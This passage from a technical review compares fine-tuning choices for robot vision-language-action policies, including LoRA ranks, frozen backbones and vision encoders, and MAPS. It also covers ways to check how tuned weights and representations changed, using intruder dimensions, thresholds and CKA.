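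So one study finds that π0 gains nothing beyond rank 32, and the other finds that rank 32 gives half the success of full fine-tuning. The treatment of the vision encoder probably explains much of the gap. At rank 32, Kim and colleagues trained 2.4% of π0, which is too little to include a fully trained vision encoder. The UR5e run with adapters in all three parts trained 2.7%, and it also did badly. If these are the two runs to compare, the studies agree that rank 32 is too small when the vision encoder has to make do with adapters. They appear to conflict only because the UR5e sweep removed that restriction. (Both runs happen to score about 0.4, but one figure is partial progress and the other complete success.)

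The method that Kim and colleagues propose, LoRA-SP, gives some independent support for this reading. It replaces the fixed correction $BA$ with

$$\Delta W(x) = U\,\mathrm{diag}(s(x))\,V$$

Here $U$ and $V$ hold 128 trainable directions, and a small network computes a strength $s_i(x)$ for each of them from the input $x$. For each input, the method keeps only the smallest set of directions whose squared strengths sum to 90% of the total. In SmolVLA, a smaller policy also tuned with this method, the vision encoder again used the most directions, with an average of 84 active, compared with 35 in the language model and 34 in the action expert.

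In the main comparison, LoRA-SP matched full fine-tuning of π0 on all four tasks together, at 83.3%, though another table in the same paper lists a lower score for opening the pot. LoRA-SP trains about as many parameters as rank-128 LoRA, so if the result holds, the shared policy's problem was mainly that it used the same directions for every input, rather than that it had too few. The policy tuned with LoRA-SP is harder to inspect, because the correction varies with the input and no single merged matrix can represent it.

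The robot is another likely cause. π0's pretraining data include UR5e arms but not PiPER arms. Kim and colleagues compared the updates from full fine-tuning on PiPER data with those from a dataset recorded on Franka arms, which are also in the pretraining data. In every part of the model, capturing 99% of the updates' energy took more directions for PiPER than for Franka. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best. A rank sweep on one arm, run once with vision adapters and once with a fully trained vision encoder, would separate the two explanations, but neither study ran one.

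### Adapters in the expert, the backbone or both

A simulated benchmark shows more clearly where adapters help. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) built VLAFlow, a framework for comparing training methods on a π0-type policy with a 4-billion-parameter backbone. They pretrained the entire policy on about 5,000 hours of robot data, then adapted it to LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups, and tested it 500 times on each group. They applied adapters only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

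| What LIBERO training changed | Adapter parameters (millions) | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | None | 97.5% |
| Adapters in the expert, rank 256 | 51.9 | 76.8% |
| Adapters in the expert, rank 512 | 103.8 | 78.6% |
| Adapters in the language model, rank 256, and the whole expert | 94.4 | 97.1% |
| Adapters in both, rank 256 | 146.3 | 97.8% |

Xia and colleagues' table lists 94.4 million trainable parameters for the adapter run, but that count appears to include only the adapters. Their appendix states that the action expert, the network that produces the actions, was also "fully trainable" in this setting. Because the run retrained all 36 layers of the expert, it does not show that a small change to the backbone is enough by itself.

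The run with adapters in both parts is better evidence. Its trained-parameter count equals the sum of the two sets of adapters, which suggests that the expert's original weights stayed fixed. If so, adding rank-256 adapters to the language model raised success from 76.8% to 97.8% with the same adapter setup in the expert. With 2,000 trials per run, the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Xia and colleagues conclude that both the backbone and the expert need some capacity to adapt. Their results support this when the expert is trained only through adapters. They don't report a run that freezes the backbone and trains the entire expert, so training the expert alone might be enough. The expert's task was also unusually hard, because LIBERO defines actions differently from the pretraining data and the expert had to adjust through adapters on two attention matrices per layer.

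### Frozen backbones that fail and frozen backbones that work

Of these choices, only freezing the whole backbone guarantees that every backbone activation stays the same for a given input, so its effect on performance matters most to anyone who hopes to keep an earlier analysis of the model. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* tried it as the simplest way to protect what the backbone had learned from the web. The policy combined a new action expert with a backbone that had never been trained on robot data. On tasks such as putting household items in a kitchen drawer and folding shirts, with ten episodes per task, the paper reports 0% performance for the frozen version. It attributes this to the lack of robot data in vision-language models' original training, which leaves their representations without enough information for skilled control.

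Missing robot data can't be the whole explanation. The backbone in the UR5e study had already gone through π0's robot pretraining, yet the policy reached only 0.15 when just the expert was trained. VLAFlow's frozen backbone had also learned from robot data, and its policy succeeded in 78.6% of trials when only adapters in the expert were trained. A simulated tabletop seen from standard cameras may need less new visual processing than bolts and bearings in a particular workshop.

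Other policies work with a frozen backbone by design. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and Hugging Face's SmolVLA, both from 2025, leave the vision-language model fixed and train the action module along with small connecting layers. They differ from the failed attempts in ways that probably help:

- NVIDIA started from a vision-language model that had already received extra training in locating objects and in physical understanding, so the frozen features carry more of what a robot needs.
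- SmolVLA uses only the lower half of its language model's layers. The action expert thus avoids the last layers, which are the most specialised for predicting words and which, in π0, full fine-tuning changed along the most directions.
- In both policies the action module learned from a large amount of robot data with the backbone already fixed. A user who later tunes the policy begins with a module that has long practice in using those particular features.

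That last condition isn't enough on its own, since the expert in the knowledge-insulation test also trained on a large robot dataset with a fixed backbone. No published comparison varies these factors one at a time. A frozen policy's success also doesn't measure how much better it would have been with a trainable backbone.

### When freezing the vision encoder helps

OpenVLA and the UR5e study both found that freezing the vision encoder hurts performance. *MAPS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for two smaller relatives of OpenVLA. Each model has two vision encoders: DINOv2, which captures shape and depth well, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. The team froze different parts and tested one model on SimplerEnv, a simulator that recreates scenes from real robot datasets, and the other on LIBERO.

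On 90 LIBERO tasks like those in training, freezing both vision encoders raised success from 83% to 92%. Freezing the language model instead cut it to 29%, and freezing the whole backbone cut it to 19%. On familiar SimplerEnv tasks, freezing both vision encoders raised success from 13.5% to 20%, and freezing either one alone raised it to about 31%. Freezing the language model cut it to zero. Training the vision encoders with a frozen language model, a combination the UR5e study did not test, therefore did badly in both simulators.

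Most of the average gain on SimplerEnv from freezing SigLIP comes from one task. With SigLIP frozen, the policy moved an eggplant successfully in 90% of trials, compared with 2% after full fine-tuning. Its success rate fell from 22% to 12% on the spoon task and from 30% to 10% on the carrot task. Freezing DINOv2 raised scores on all four tasks.

Huang and colleagues also state that freezing the early language layers improves performance in unfamiliar settings by 1 to 3 points. This holds on LIBERO, but all scores in unfamiliar settings there are below 5%, so such differences mean little. On SimplerEnv, freezing the same layers reduced scores on familiar tasks to zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a freezing pattern can help on one benchmark and hurt on another.

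The test images might explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. SimplerEnv uses rendered scenes, but the policy learned from real photographs, so fitting the vision encoder closely to the training images hurts performance there. In the UR5e study, the cameras and workspace were the same in training and testing, so a close fit could only help. This doesn't explain the LIBERO gain, because those tests use familiar scenes. Having fewer parameters to overfit may account for a smaller part of that gain, but the experiments don't test this.

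Huang and colleagues then replace freezing with a limit on distance. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights of a layer and $\tilde\theta_t$ the weights after an ordinary training step. When the current gradient suggests that the drift away from $\theta_0$ is unhelpful, the method pulls the weights part of the way back:

$$\theta_t = \tilde\theta_t - \lambda\, r_t\,(\tilde\theta_t - \theta_0), \qquad r_t = \frac{\max(0,\ \gamma_t - \gamma_{t-1})}{\gamma_t}$$

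$\gamma_t$ is the distance from $\theta_0$ after the step and $\gamma_{t-1}$ the distance before it. If a step would increase the distance from 1.0 to 1.1, the final distance is 1.1 with $\lambda = 0$, 1.05 with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 1.0 with $\lambda = 1$. An older version of the method, which applies one $\lambda$ to the entire model, helped familiar SimplerEnv tasks (26.5% against 13.5%) more than unfamiliar ones (13.6% against 8.9%). MAPS sets $\lambda$ separately for each part, with a tight limit on early vision layers that loosens towards the later language layers. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 30% across several benchmarks and a real Franka arm.

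MAPS trains every parameter but restrains how far the weights move from their starting values. LoRA trains few parameters and does not limit how far the weights can move. The training configuration for a MAPS policy would look like full fine-tuning, although the policy's vision weights may have moved less than those of a LoRA run.

### Freezing during pretraining only

Some developers freeze layers while the policy learns from large robot datasets, then unfreeze them for the final tuning. For *VLAct*, the backbone described in *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), developers froze the vision encoder and the lower half of the language model during training on data from many kinds of robot. They also mixed in image captions to preserve general visual knowledge. Users then attach a new action head and train the whole model. *Beyond Data Scaling* credits the temporary freezing with gains of 3.7% on LIBERO-Plus,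 a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, wording and object positions, and 3.4% on a benchmark with two-armed AgileX robots.

Xia and colleagues froze the entire backbone during robot pretraining, then tuned the whole policy on ordinary LIBERO. It scored 74.9% on LIBERO-Plus, against 68.8% when the backbone was also trained on the robot data and 59.9% without any robot pretraining. The advantage was greatest on noisy images (81.9% against 57.4%). On SimplerEnv tasks for the WidowX, a small robot arm, the frozen version did worse, scoring 54.4% against 65.9% for the version pretrained with an unfrozen backbone. Freezing kept the backbone robust to poor images but prevented it from learning something useful for a different robot.

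Blocking gradients from the expert also gave mixed results. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* found that it improves instruction following, but in VLAFlow's version, the policy scored 45.8% on LIBERO-Plus with the block and 72.3% without it. The difference is likely due to what the backbone learned from instead. The knowledge-insulation recipe trains the backbone on detailed action tokens at full weight, whereas VLAFlow used written descriptions of the movement, such as how many centimetres the hand moved forward, at a tenth of the weight of the action loss. That signal may have been too weak for the backbone to learn what the expert needed.

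When judging a finished policy, the training stage in which parts were frozen matters as much as which parts were frozen. A vision encoder that was frozen in pretraining but trained afterwards is not guaranteed to match the one in the original vision-language model, even if the model's description says it was frozen.

### Weighing the options

On a new robot with its own cameras, the evidence favours training the vision encoder, either fully or through high-rank adapters with a learning rate chosen for them. A frozen vision encoder is worth trying when the deployed robot will see scenes unlike those in its demonstrations. Freezing the language model while training the vision encoder did badly wherever it was tested. Because results depend heavily on the robot, a pilot with two or three configurations and a few dozen attempts each is a better guide than any published ranking.

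In these studies, the setups that guarantee more unchanged activations succeed less often at the task. On the UR5e, training only the expert leaves every backbone activation unchanged, but the resulting policy rarely gets past the first steps. The LoRA run that performed well also trained the whole vision encoder, so at most the initial word vectors in the backbone are guaranteed to stay the same. We can't tell from its success rate how much the other activations changed.

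| Choice | Result | Full fine-tuning | Conditions of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA everywhere, rank 32 | 68.2% success | 69.7% | OpenVLA, Franka arm, 33 attempts |
| Vision encoder frozen, rest trained | 47.0% success | 69.7% | Same |
| Last layer and token embeddings only | 30.3% success | 69.7% | Same |
| LoRA rank 32, vision encoder fully trained | 0.74 progress | 0.76 | π0, UR5e arm, four assembly tasks, 80 attempts |
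| LoRA everywhere, rank 32 | 0.43 progress | 0.76 | Same |
| Backbone frozen, expert trained | 0.15 progress | 0.76 | Same |
| LoRA rank 128, one policy per task | 93.3% success | 86.7% | π0, PiPER arm unseen in pretraining, about 60 attempts |
| LoRA rank 128, one policy for four tasks | 60.0% success | 83.3% | Same |
| Backbone frozen, adapters in the expert | 78.6% success | 97.5% | VLAFlow, LIBERO simulation, robot-pretrained backbone, 2,000 attempts |
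| Adapters in language model and expert | 97.8% success | 97.5% | Same |
| Backbone frozen, new expert | 0% performance | Not comparable | Backbone without robot training, real drawer and shirt tasks, 10 episodes each |
| Both vision encoders frozen | 92% success | 83% | Small OpenVLA relative, 90 familiar LIBERO tasks |
| Language model frozen, vision trained | 29% success | 83% | Same |
| Vision and lower language layers frozen in pretraining only | Gain of 3.7% | Not comparable | VLAct, LIBERO-Plus simulation, everything trained afterwards |

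## Checking how the weights changed: size, rank and intruder dimensions

Comparing a policy's checkpoints from before and after tuning partly reveals how far the policy has moved from its starting point, which success rates don't show. Subtracting a matrix's original weights $W_0$ from its tuned weights $W_t$ gives the update $\Delta W$. This requires no robot, camera images or access to the training run. The size and rank of $\Delta W$ are easy to compute, but neither shows whether the matrix now acts on its inputs differently. Researchers working on language models have therefore also compared the leading directions of the old and new matrices, and found differences associated with forgetting.

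### Size, rank and singular vectors

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part measures how far the input extends along $v_i$, multiplies that amount by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The right singular vectors $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are the left singular vectors $u_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are listed from largest to smallest, so the first parts correspond to the input directions the matrix amplifies most.

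The size of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, and dividing it by the size of $W_0$ makes layers comparable. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. If a LoRA adapter was merged in 16-bit precision, rounding errors will give the difference between the checkpoints full rank, so the count should include only the singular values that clearly exceed the rounding noise.

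Two updates of the same size can affect a weight matrix differently. An update with one singular value of 5 has size 5, and so does an update with a hundred singular values of 0.5. If the matrix's own singular values go up to 1, the first update can add a new leading direction, while the second may only adjust the existing directions.

### The intruder test

Shuttleworth and colleagues based a test on this difference. It uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine's sign doesn't matter, because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged.

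1. Compute the SVD of $W_0$ and of $W_t$.
2. Take the $k$ left singular vectors of $W_t$ with the largest singular values. The main experiments use $k = 10$.
3. For each of them, compute the cosine with every left singular vector of $W_0$, including the weakest, and keep the largest result.
4. If that largest cosine is below a threshold $\varepsilon$, count the vector as an intruder dimension.
5. Repeat for every matrix in the model and add up the counts.

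A small example shows how few trained numbers an intruder dimension requires. Let $W_0$ be a 100 × 100 matrix with 1.00, 0.99, ..., 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are those diagonal entries, and its singular vectors are the 100 coordinate axes. Let $u$ be the unit vector whose 100 entries are all 0.1. Adding $5uu^\top$ to $W_0$ is a rank-1 LoRA update with $B = 5u$ and $A = u^\top$. The update has 200 trained numbers, compared with 10,000 entries in the matrix, and raises every entry by 0.05.

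The largest singular value rises from 1 to about 5.52. The new leading vector is spread almost evenly over all 100 axes, and its cosines with the old singular vectors lie between 0.09 and 0.11, well below the threshold $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so it is an intruder. The next nine vectors are not intruders, because each matches an old vector with a cosine between 0.85 and 0.96. Each match is one place further down the list than before, so the old leading vector is now second. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the same shift after LoRA tuning in LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

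### Intruders and forgetting in language models

Shuttleworth and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on six classification tasks with LoRA ranks from 1 to 64. They also examined LLaMA2-7B checkpoints that other researchers had tuned on mathematics or code. In RoBERTa, LoRA consistently produced intruders at ranks up to 16. In LLaMA2-7B, it produced them at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten vectors, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, at which many more vectors count as intruders.

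They measured forgetting in RoBERTa by how much worse it predicted text like that of its pretraining. For LLaMA2-7B, they used this kind of measure and scores on three unrelated reasoning benchmarks. The number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation with forgetting of 0.971 in RoBERTa and 0.59 in LLaMA2-7B, where 1 means that the two always rise together. It had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the new task in either model.

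The figure of 0.971 comes from a single task, with one LoRA rank trained at several learning rates and measured after each pass through the data. Higher learning rates and longer training could increase both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest intruder in each matrix of a tuned model and shrank it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

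Setting $\lambda = 1$ changes nothing, and setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder dimension. The table shows the percentage changes from the tuned model at $\lambda = 0.3$.

| Model and new task | LoRA rank | Change in forgetting | Change in accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | −33.3% | −0.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 64 | −29.1% | −5.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −46.5% | −15.0% |
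| LLaMA2-7B, code | 256 | −12.8% | −4.3% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | −50.6% | −1.6% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | −14.5% | −8.3% |

The top row is the most striking case, since a third of the forgetting disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy. But the rank-16 adapter for the same task lost 15% of its accuracy, so the new task depends on at least some intruder dimensions. A milder reduction, to $\lambda = 0.7$, lowered accuracy by at most 2.7% across the twelve models tested and removed 4% to 33% of the forgetting.

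The control was to shrink a pretrained direction with a similar singular value, which increased forgetting. This control is weaker than it looks because a direction learned in pretraining is likely to be useful for predicting pretraining text, so shrinking it should increase forgetting whether or not intruders are special. A fairer comparison would shrink some other part of $\Delta W$ by the same amount.

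### The same adapter with different settings

LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but this depends on settings, such as the learning rate, that don't appear in the parameter count. In the learning-rate experiment, every run reached similar accuracy after five passes through the data, but the runs with higher rates had more intruder dimensions and forgot more. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

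The scale $\alpha$ also matters. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared a fixed $\alpha$ of 8 with the common choice of $\alpha = 2r$, which keeps the multiplier $\alpha/r$ at 2 for every rank. Accuracy on the new tasks was about the same, but with $\alpha$ fixed at 8, even very large ranks produced intruders and the models forgot more. A high-rank adapter can therefore concentrate its update in a few directions. The number of intruders also grew with the amount of fine-tuning data before levelling off, but did not depend on the random seed.

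LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it forgot more when a model was tuned on one task after another. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA adapter into the weights after each task and starting a new one for the next. After each task they tested the model on all six, retraining only the final classifier for each test. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but LoRA's performance on earlier tasks then fell faster at every rank, and it fell most at the lowest ranks. With LoRA, each task added its own intruder dimensions, whereas full fine-tuning largely kept the original singular vectors.

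A laboratory that teaches its robot one task at a time and merges each adapter before training the next follows the same procedure. Each run trains few parameters, but the changes to the weights add up. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task, which avoids this build-up, though the robot then needs a way to select which adapter to load.

### How strong an update must be to create an intruder

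In the 100 × 100 example, the leading vector's behaviour follows from a short calculation. Replace the 5 by an adjustable strength $\theta$. If $y$ is a singular vector of $W_0 + \theta uu^\top$ with singular value $\lambda$, then for each entry $i$

$$\sigma_i y_i + \theta u_i (u\cdot y) = \lambda y_i$$

Solving for $y_i$ gives

$$y_i = \theta\,(u\cdot y)\,\frac{u_i}{\lambda - \sigma_i}$$

Multiplying both sides by $u_i$ and adding over all $i$ produces $u\cdot y$ on both sides. It cancels, which leaves

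$$\frac{1}{\theta} = \sum_i \frac{u_i^2}{\lambda - \sigma_i}$$

When $\theta$ is small, the new leading value $\lambda$ is just above the old one. The denominator $\lambda - \sigma_1$ is tiny, so the entry $y_1$ is much larger than the others and the new vector nearly coincides with the old leading vector. As $\theta$ grows, $\lambda$ moves away from all the old values, the denominators become more alike, and the vector spreads over all the axes. Its largest cosine falls below 0.5 when $\theta$ reaches about 0.29.

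Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, extend this reasoning to the matrices of real models. Those aren't symmetric, and an adapter reads from one direction and writes to another. They assume that both directions lie at random relative to the old singular vectors. In a square matrix with $n$ rows, each squared overlap is then close to $1/n$, and the products of left and right overlaps cancel because their signs are random. The condition becomes

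$$\frac{1}{\theta} = \varphi(\lambda), \qquad \varphi(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{\lambda^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

Above the largest old singular value, $\varphi$ falls as $\lambda$ rises, so a stronger update produces a larger singular value. Let $z_0$ be a point just above the largest old value. An update needs a strength of at least $\bar\theta = 1/\varphi(z_0)$ to produce a singular value of at least $z_0$. The same argument works for rectangular matrices, with an extra term.

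For a LoRA adapter, the strength is the largest singular value of $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. Dividing the threshold by it gives the critical scale

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\sigma_1(BA)}$$

A matrix with $s^* = 4$ would gain an intruder dimension only if its adapter were four times its trained strength, whereas one with $s^* = 0.5$ would already have an intruder at half the trained strength. The threshold $\bar\theta$ depends only on the original weights, so anyone can compute it before training.

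The formula doesn't specify how far $z_0$ should be above the largest old value. In the small example, placing it 1% above gives a threshold of 0.34 and placing it 3% above gives 0.46, while the exact threshold is 0.29. Xie and Alanwar varied the distance from 0.01% to 3%. In their five ordinary text-generating models, the threshold of a typical layer changed by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 over this range, so an individual value of $s^*$ is a rough estimate.

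### Testing the threshold

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven models, at ranks 16 and 256. For each adapted matrix, they multiplied the update by 25 strengths and recorded the first strength at which an intruder appeared, using the top ten vectors and a cosine threshold of 0.5. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value in 82% of 9,840 such tests.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the measured thresholds within one adapter are close together. Predicting the adapter's median measured threshold for every layer would score 83%, though the median is known only after running the tests. The formula is more useful for telling layers apart. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. A simpler rule, that an intruder appears when the update's strength exceeds the matrix's largest singular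 value, was better at ordering layers by their thresholds. Its rank correlation with the measurements was 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the formula. A refined version of the formula, which combines two ways of choosing the top of the old spectrum, predicted 98% of thresholds within a factor of two. Xie and Alanwar chose that combination after seeing their own results, but it did equally well on six adapters that other people had trained.

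Models tuned at the same rank differed widely, which is the most useful finding for someone judging a tuned policy. With the same recipe at rank 256, the share of layers with intruders was 0% in OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% in Qwen and Llama, 45% in Mamba and 91% in Mistral. Rank and parameter count can't explain this range. The models' original singular values account for much of it, since an update of a given strength is far above the threshold in one model and well below it in another.

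Halving the learning rate for the Mistral adapter cut the share of layers past the threshold from 91% to 27%. Forgetting, measured as the rise in perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts text) on Wikipedia articles, fell from 4.71 to 1.12. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. The same change made little difference to Qwen, whose adapter had raised perplexity by only 0.35 at the original rate. A developer could therefore use the weights from the original run to decide whether another run at a lower learning rate is worth the expense.

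Xie and Alanwar also tested whether the layers above the threshold cause the forgetting or just have larger updates. They strengthened the adapter in only those layers, then in only the others, and matched the total size of the weight change. With the Mistral adapter at twice its trained strength, changing the layers above the threshold raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while changing the layers below it raised perplexity to 39. The ratio of 240 compares a model that can no longer predict text with one that is already badly damaged. The ratios for Qwen and Llama were only about 1.5, and the Qwen test used four times the trained strength. The effect went in the same direction in all three models, but it could be modest at normal strengths.

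Xie and Alanwar separated size from direction more cleanly by applying artificial updates, all of the same size, to about two dozen Qwen matrices.

- A single random direction produced intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength.
- Sixteen random directions needed about three times the strength.
- Updates along the matrix's own leading singular vectors produced no intruders at any strength.

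This may also explain why full fine-tuning produced so few intruder dimensions. In Qwen and Llama, it spread each update over roughly 350 to 385 directions, so the strongest direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. Full fine-tuning of π0 also spread its updates over hundreds of directions, so the same may be true there, but confirming this would require computing the thresholds for π0's own matrices.

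### A low cosine doesn't make a direction new

A vector can have a low cosine with every old singular vector and still lie entirely within their span, the set of all directions that combinations of them can produce. An intruder dimension may therefore be a direction that the original matrix already had, despite its name. Shuttleworth and colleagues acknowledge this. In $n$ dimensions, a vector spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular axes has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, which is about 0.016 for a matrix with 4,096 rows.

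Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, replace the cosine with a test based on the span of the leading singular vectors of $W_0$. They keep just enough of these vectors to account for a chosen share of the matrix's squared size. A direction in the tuned matrix counts as an intruder if almost none of its squared length lies within that span. The test has to leave out the weaker singular vectors because the full set for a square, full-rank matrix spans the whole space, so no direction could count as an intruder.

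The two tests give opposite results for the 100 × 100 example. The new leading vector is an intruder by the cosine test, because its cosine with each old vector is only about 0.1. Under the span test, keeping 99% of the squared size of $W_0$ requires its 79 strongest axes. About 82% of the new vector's squared length lies within their span, so it is not an intruder by that test. The update took a mixture of old directions, which the matrix could already produce, and made it more than five times as strong as any direction in $W_0$.

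The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose training instead adds 5 to the smallest diagonal entry, raising it from 0.01 to 5.01. The new leading vector is exactly one of the old singular vectors, with a cosine of 1, so the cosine test doesn't flag it. But that vector was the weakest of the hundred and lies outside the span of the leading 79, so the span test counts it as an intruder. This case is plausible because Hu and colleagues found that their GPT-3 update amplified directions that were weak in the original matrix.

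Wang and colleagues give a different reason for rejecting the cosine. Shuffling a layer's hidden units changes the singular vectors, even though it can leave every output the same. In their two-unit example, swapping the units reduces the best match between old and new vectors to a cosine of 0.74. They state that their span test avoids the problem, but shuffling also changes the span of the leading vectors, unless that span fills the whole space. This matters little when comparing a tuned model with its own starting checkpoint, because ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to swap units, but it would matter when comparing two models trained separately.

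To test whether directions outside the span cause harm, they removed the part of LoRA's updates that lay outside it. This often restored some of the accuracy lost on other tasks because of the adapters. But removing part of an update also makes it smaller, so the recovery doesn't by itself show that the removed directions were especially harmful. Before the removal, most of the updates' size lay inside the span.

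### The layer's inputs decide how much its output changes

Neither test takes into account what the layer actually receives. For an input $x$, the update changes the layer's output by $\Delta W x$. The squared length of this vector is $x^\top \Delta W^\top \Delta W x$, which equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\Delta W\, x x^\top \Delta W^\top$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Delta W\, \Sigma\, \Delta W^\top\right), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

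$\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, which records how large each input feature tends to be and which features occur together. Wang and colleagues show that, for a single linear layer whose original weights fit the old data as well as possible, this quantity equals the increase in average squared error on that data. In a deep network, it measures only how much one layer's output changes when its inputs stay the same.

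The update $5uu^\top$ from the example can have almost any effect, depending on $\Sigma$. Each row below describes inputs whose 100 features all have a mean square of 1, so the original matrix has the same average output in every row.

| Inputs | Mean squared output of $W_0$ | Mean squared change from $5uu^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features always add up to zero | 33.8 | 0 |
| Features average zero and vary independently | 33.8 | 25 |
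| All features are equal | 33.8 | 2,500 |

The weights changed by the same amount in all three cases, and the matrix has the same intruder dimension. Inputs whose features add up to zero have no component along $u$, so the weight change does not affect the output. If all features are equal, the input points exactly along $u$, and the change in output is about 8.6 times as large as the original output (the square root of 2,500/33.8).

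A robot's camera images and the web images a backbone learned from generally have different second-moment matrices. The same update can therefore change a layer's output a lot on the robot's images and very little on the web images, or the reverse. This is another reason to be cautious about statements such as "the weights moved by only 1%".

One doesn't need to build $\Sigma$ to measure the effect. Run the original policy on a few hundred recorded observations, save the inputs to each adapted layer, and compute the sum of $\|\Delta W x\|^2$ divided by the sum of $\|W_0 x\|^2$. A second set of ordinary photographs and captions shows how much the same layer changed on material closer to the backbone's pretraining. For a layer with trained parameters upstream, the input changes as well, from $x_0$ to $x_t$. Its full output change is then

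$$W_t x_t - W_0 x_0 = \Delta W x_t + W_0(x_t - x_0)$$

The ratio measures only the effect of the layer's own update on the old inputs. It leaves out changes to those inputs from earlier layers, which may add to the effect of the layer's own update or partly cancel it.

### Vision encoders may behave differently

The link between intruders and forgetting was found in language models, but a robot policy also has a vision encoder. *Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and several of its variants on ViT-Base, an image classifier with a transformer architecture similar to that of many robot vision encoders. Full fine-tuning produced some of the most intruders of any method on both sets of everyday images used for tuning. When the language model RoBERTa was tuned on a grammar task, full fine-tuning produced some of the fewest, in line with the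 earlier results.

They also compared the number of intruders with the gap between a model's loss on training and test data, and found no consistent relationship. On one of the image sets, full fine-tuning had the smallest gap despite its many intruders, and on the other it did relatively badly. A low intruder count is therefore poor grounds for expecting a vision model to handle unseen images well. This is compatible with the results on forgetting, because a model can do well on new images of the kind it was tuned on and still lose earlier abilities.

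Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on seven image datasets. They compared rank-2 LoRA with their own method, which leaves $W_0$ fixed and multiplies each of a layer's input features by a trained number. On datasets other than the one used for tuning, LoRA reduced average accuracy by 1.1 to 14.1 points. Their method, which trained a quarter as many parameters, changed it by between −2.3 and +2.0 points. Rank-2 LoRA can therefore cause considerable forgetting in a vision model. The comparison doesn't show that intruder dimensions were responsible, since the two methods restrict training in different ways.

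For a robot policy, it makes sense to run the intruder test separately on the vision encoder, the language model and the action expert, and to report $k$ and $\varepsilon$ with each count. A total for the whole policy could hide large changes to the vision encoder if the large language model hardly changed. If a fully fine-tuned version of the same policy exists, its counts are a better baseline than an assumed zero, especially for the vision encoder.

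## Checking whether internal representations changed

Comparing a layer's weights misses changes in the input it receives from earlier layers, so the next check compares the activations of the original and tuned models. This can be done without a robot, but every common measure misses some kinds of change, and some of the best evidence that LoRA preserves representations doesn't come from comparing activations.

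### Recording both models on the same inputs

The choice of inputs matters because a model's representations can change on one kind of input and not on another. Frames from the new robot's demonstrations show changes on the inputs that training targeted most directly. Ordinary captioned photographs show changes in general visual knowledge, and recordings of older tasks show changes in skills the policy already had. Altered versions of the familiar scenes, with a moved camera or different lighting, are also worth including.

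These inputs should all be recordings, because two models that each control the robot soon see different images. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, avoid this by letting one checkpoint control the robot once, storing the frames, and feeding them to every checkpoint being compared.

1. Pick at least several hundred frames per set, spread over many episodes.
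2. Fix the inputs and noise as for the bitwise check. For a flow-matching expert, compare only the first refinement step, because after that each model works on a different half-finished action.
3. Save the activations after every layer, keeping image tokens, instruction tokens and action tokens apart.
4. Average the tokens within each group, which gives one vector per frame, layer and group.
5. Compare each layer with the same layer in the other model, and plot the result by depth.

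Averaging representations across tokens, or pooling, hides some changes. If a frame has 512 image tokens and 20 instruction tokens, the instruction tokens contribute less than 4% of a joint average, so their representations could change completely without moving the average much. Pooling also discards most of the information about where in the image a feature appears, which a robot needs for grasping.

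### Centred kernel alignment

The usual score for such comparisons is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ hold the original model's vectors at one layer, with a row for each of $n$ frames and a column for each of $d$ features, and let $Y$ hold the tuned model's vectors for the same frames. After subtracting each column's mean,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

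CKA runs from 0 to 1. The table $XX^\top$ lists how similar every pair of frames is in the original model, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the tuned one. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, so it measures whether the same frames resemble each other in both models. It stays at exactly 1 if the only change is shuffling a layer's units, rotating the whole space, or scaling it uniformly.
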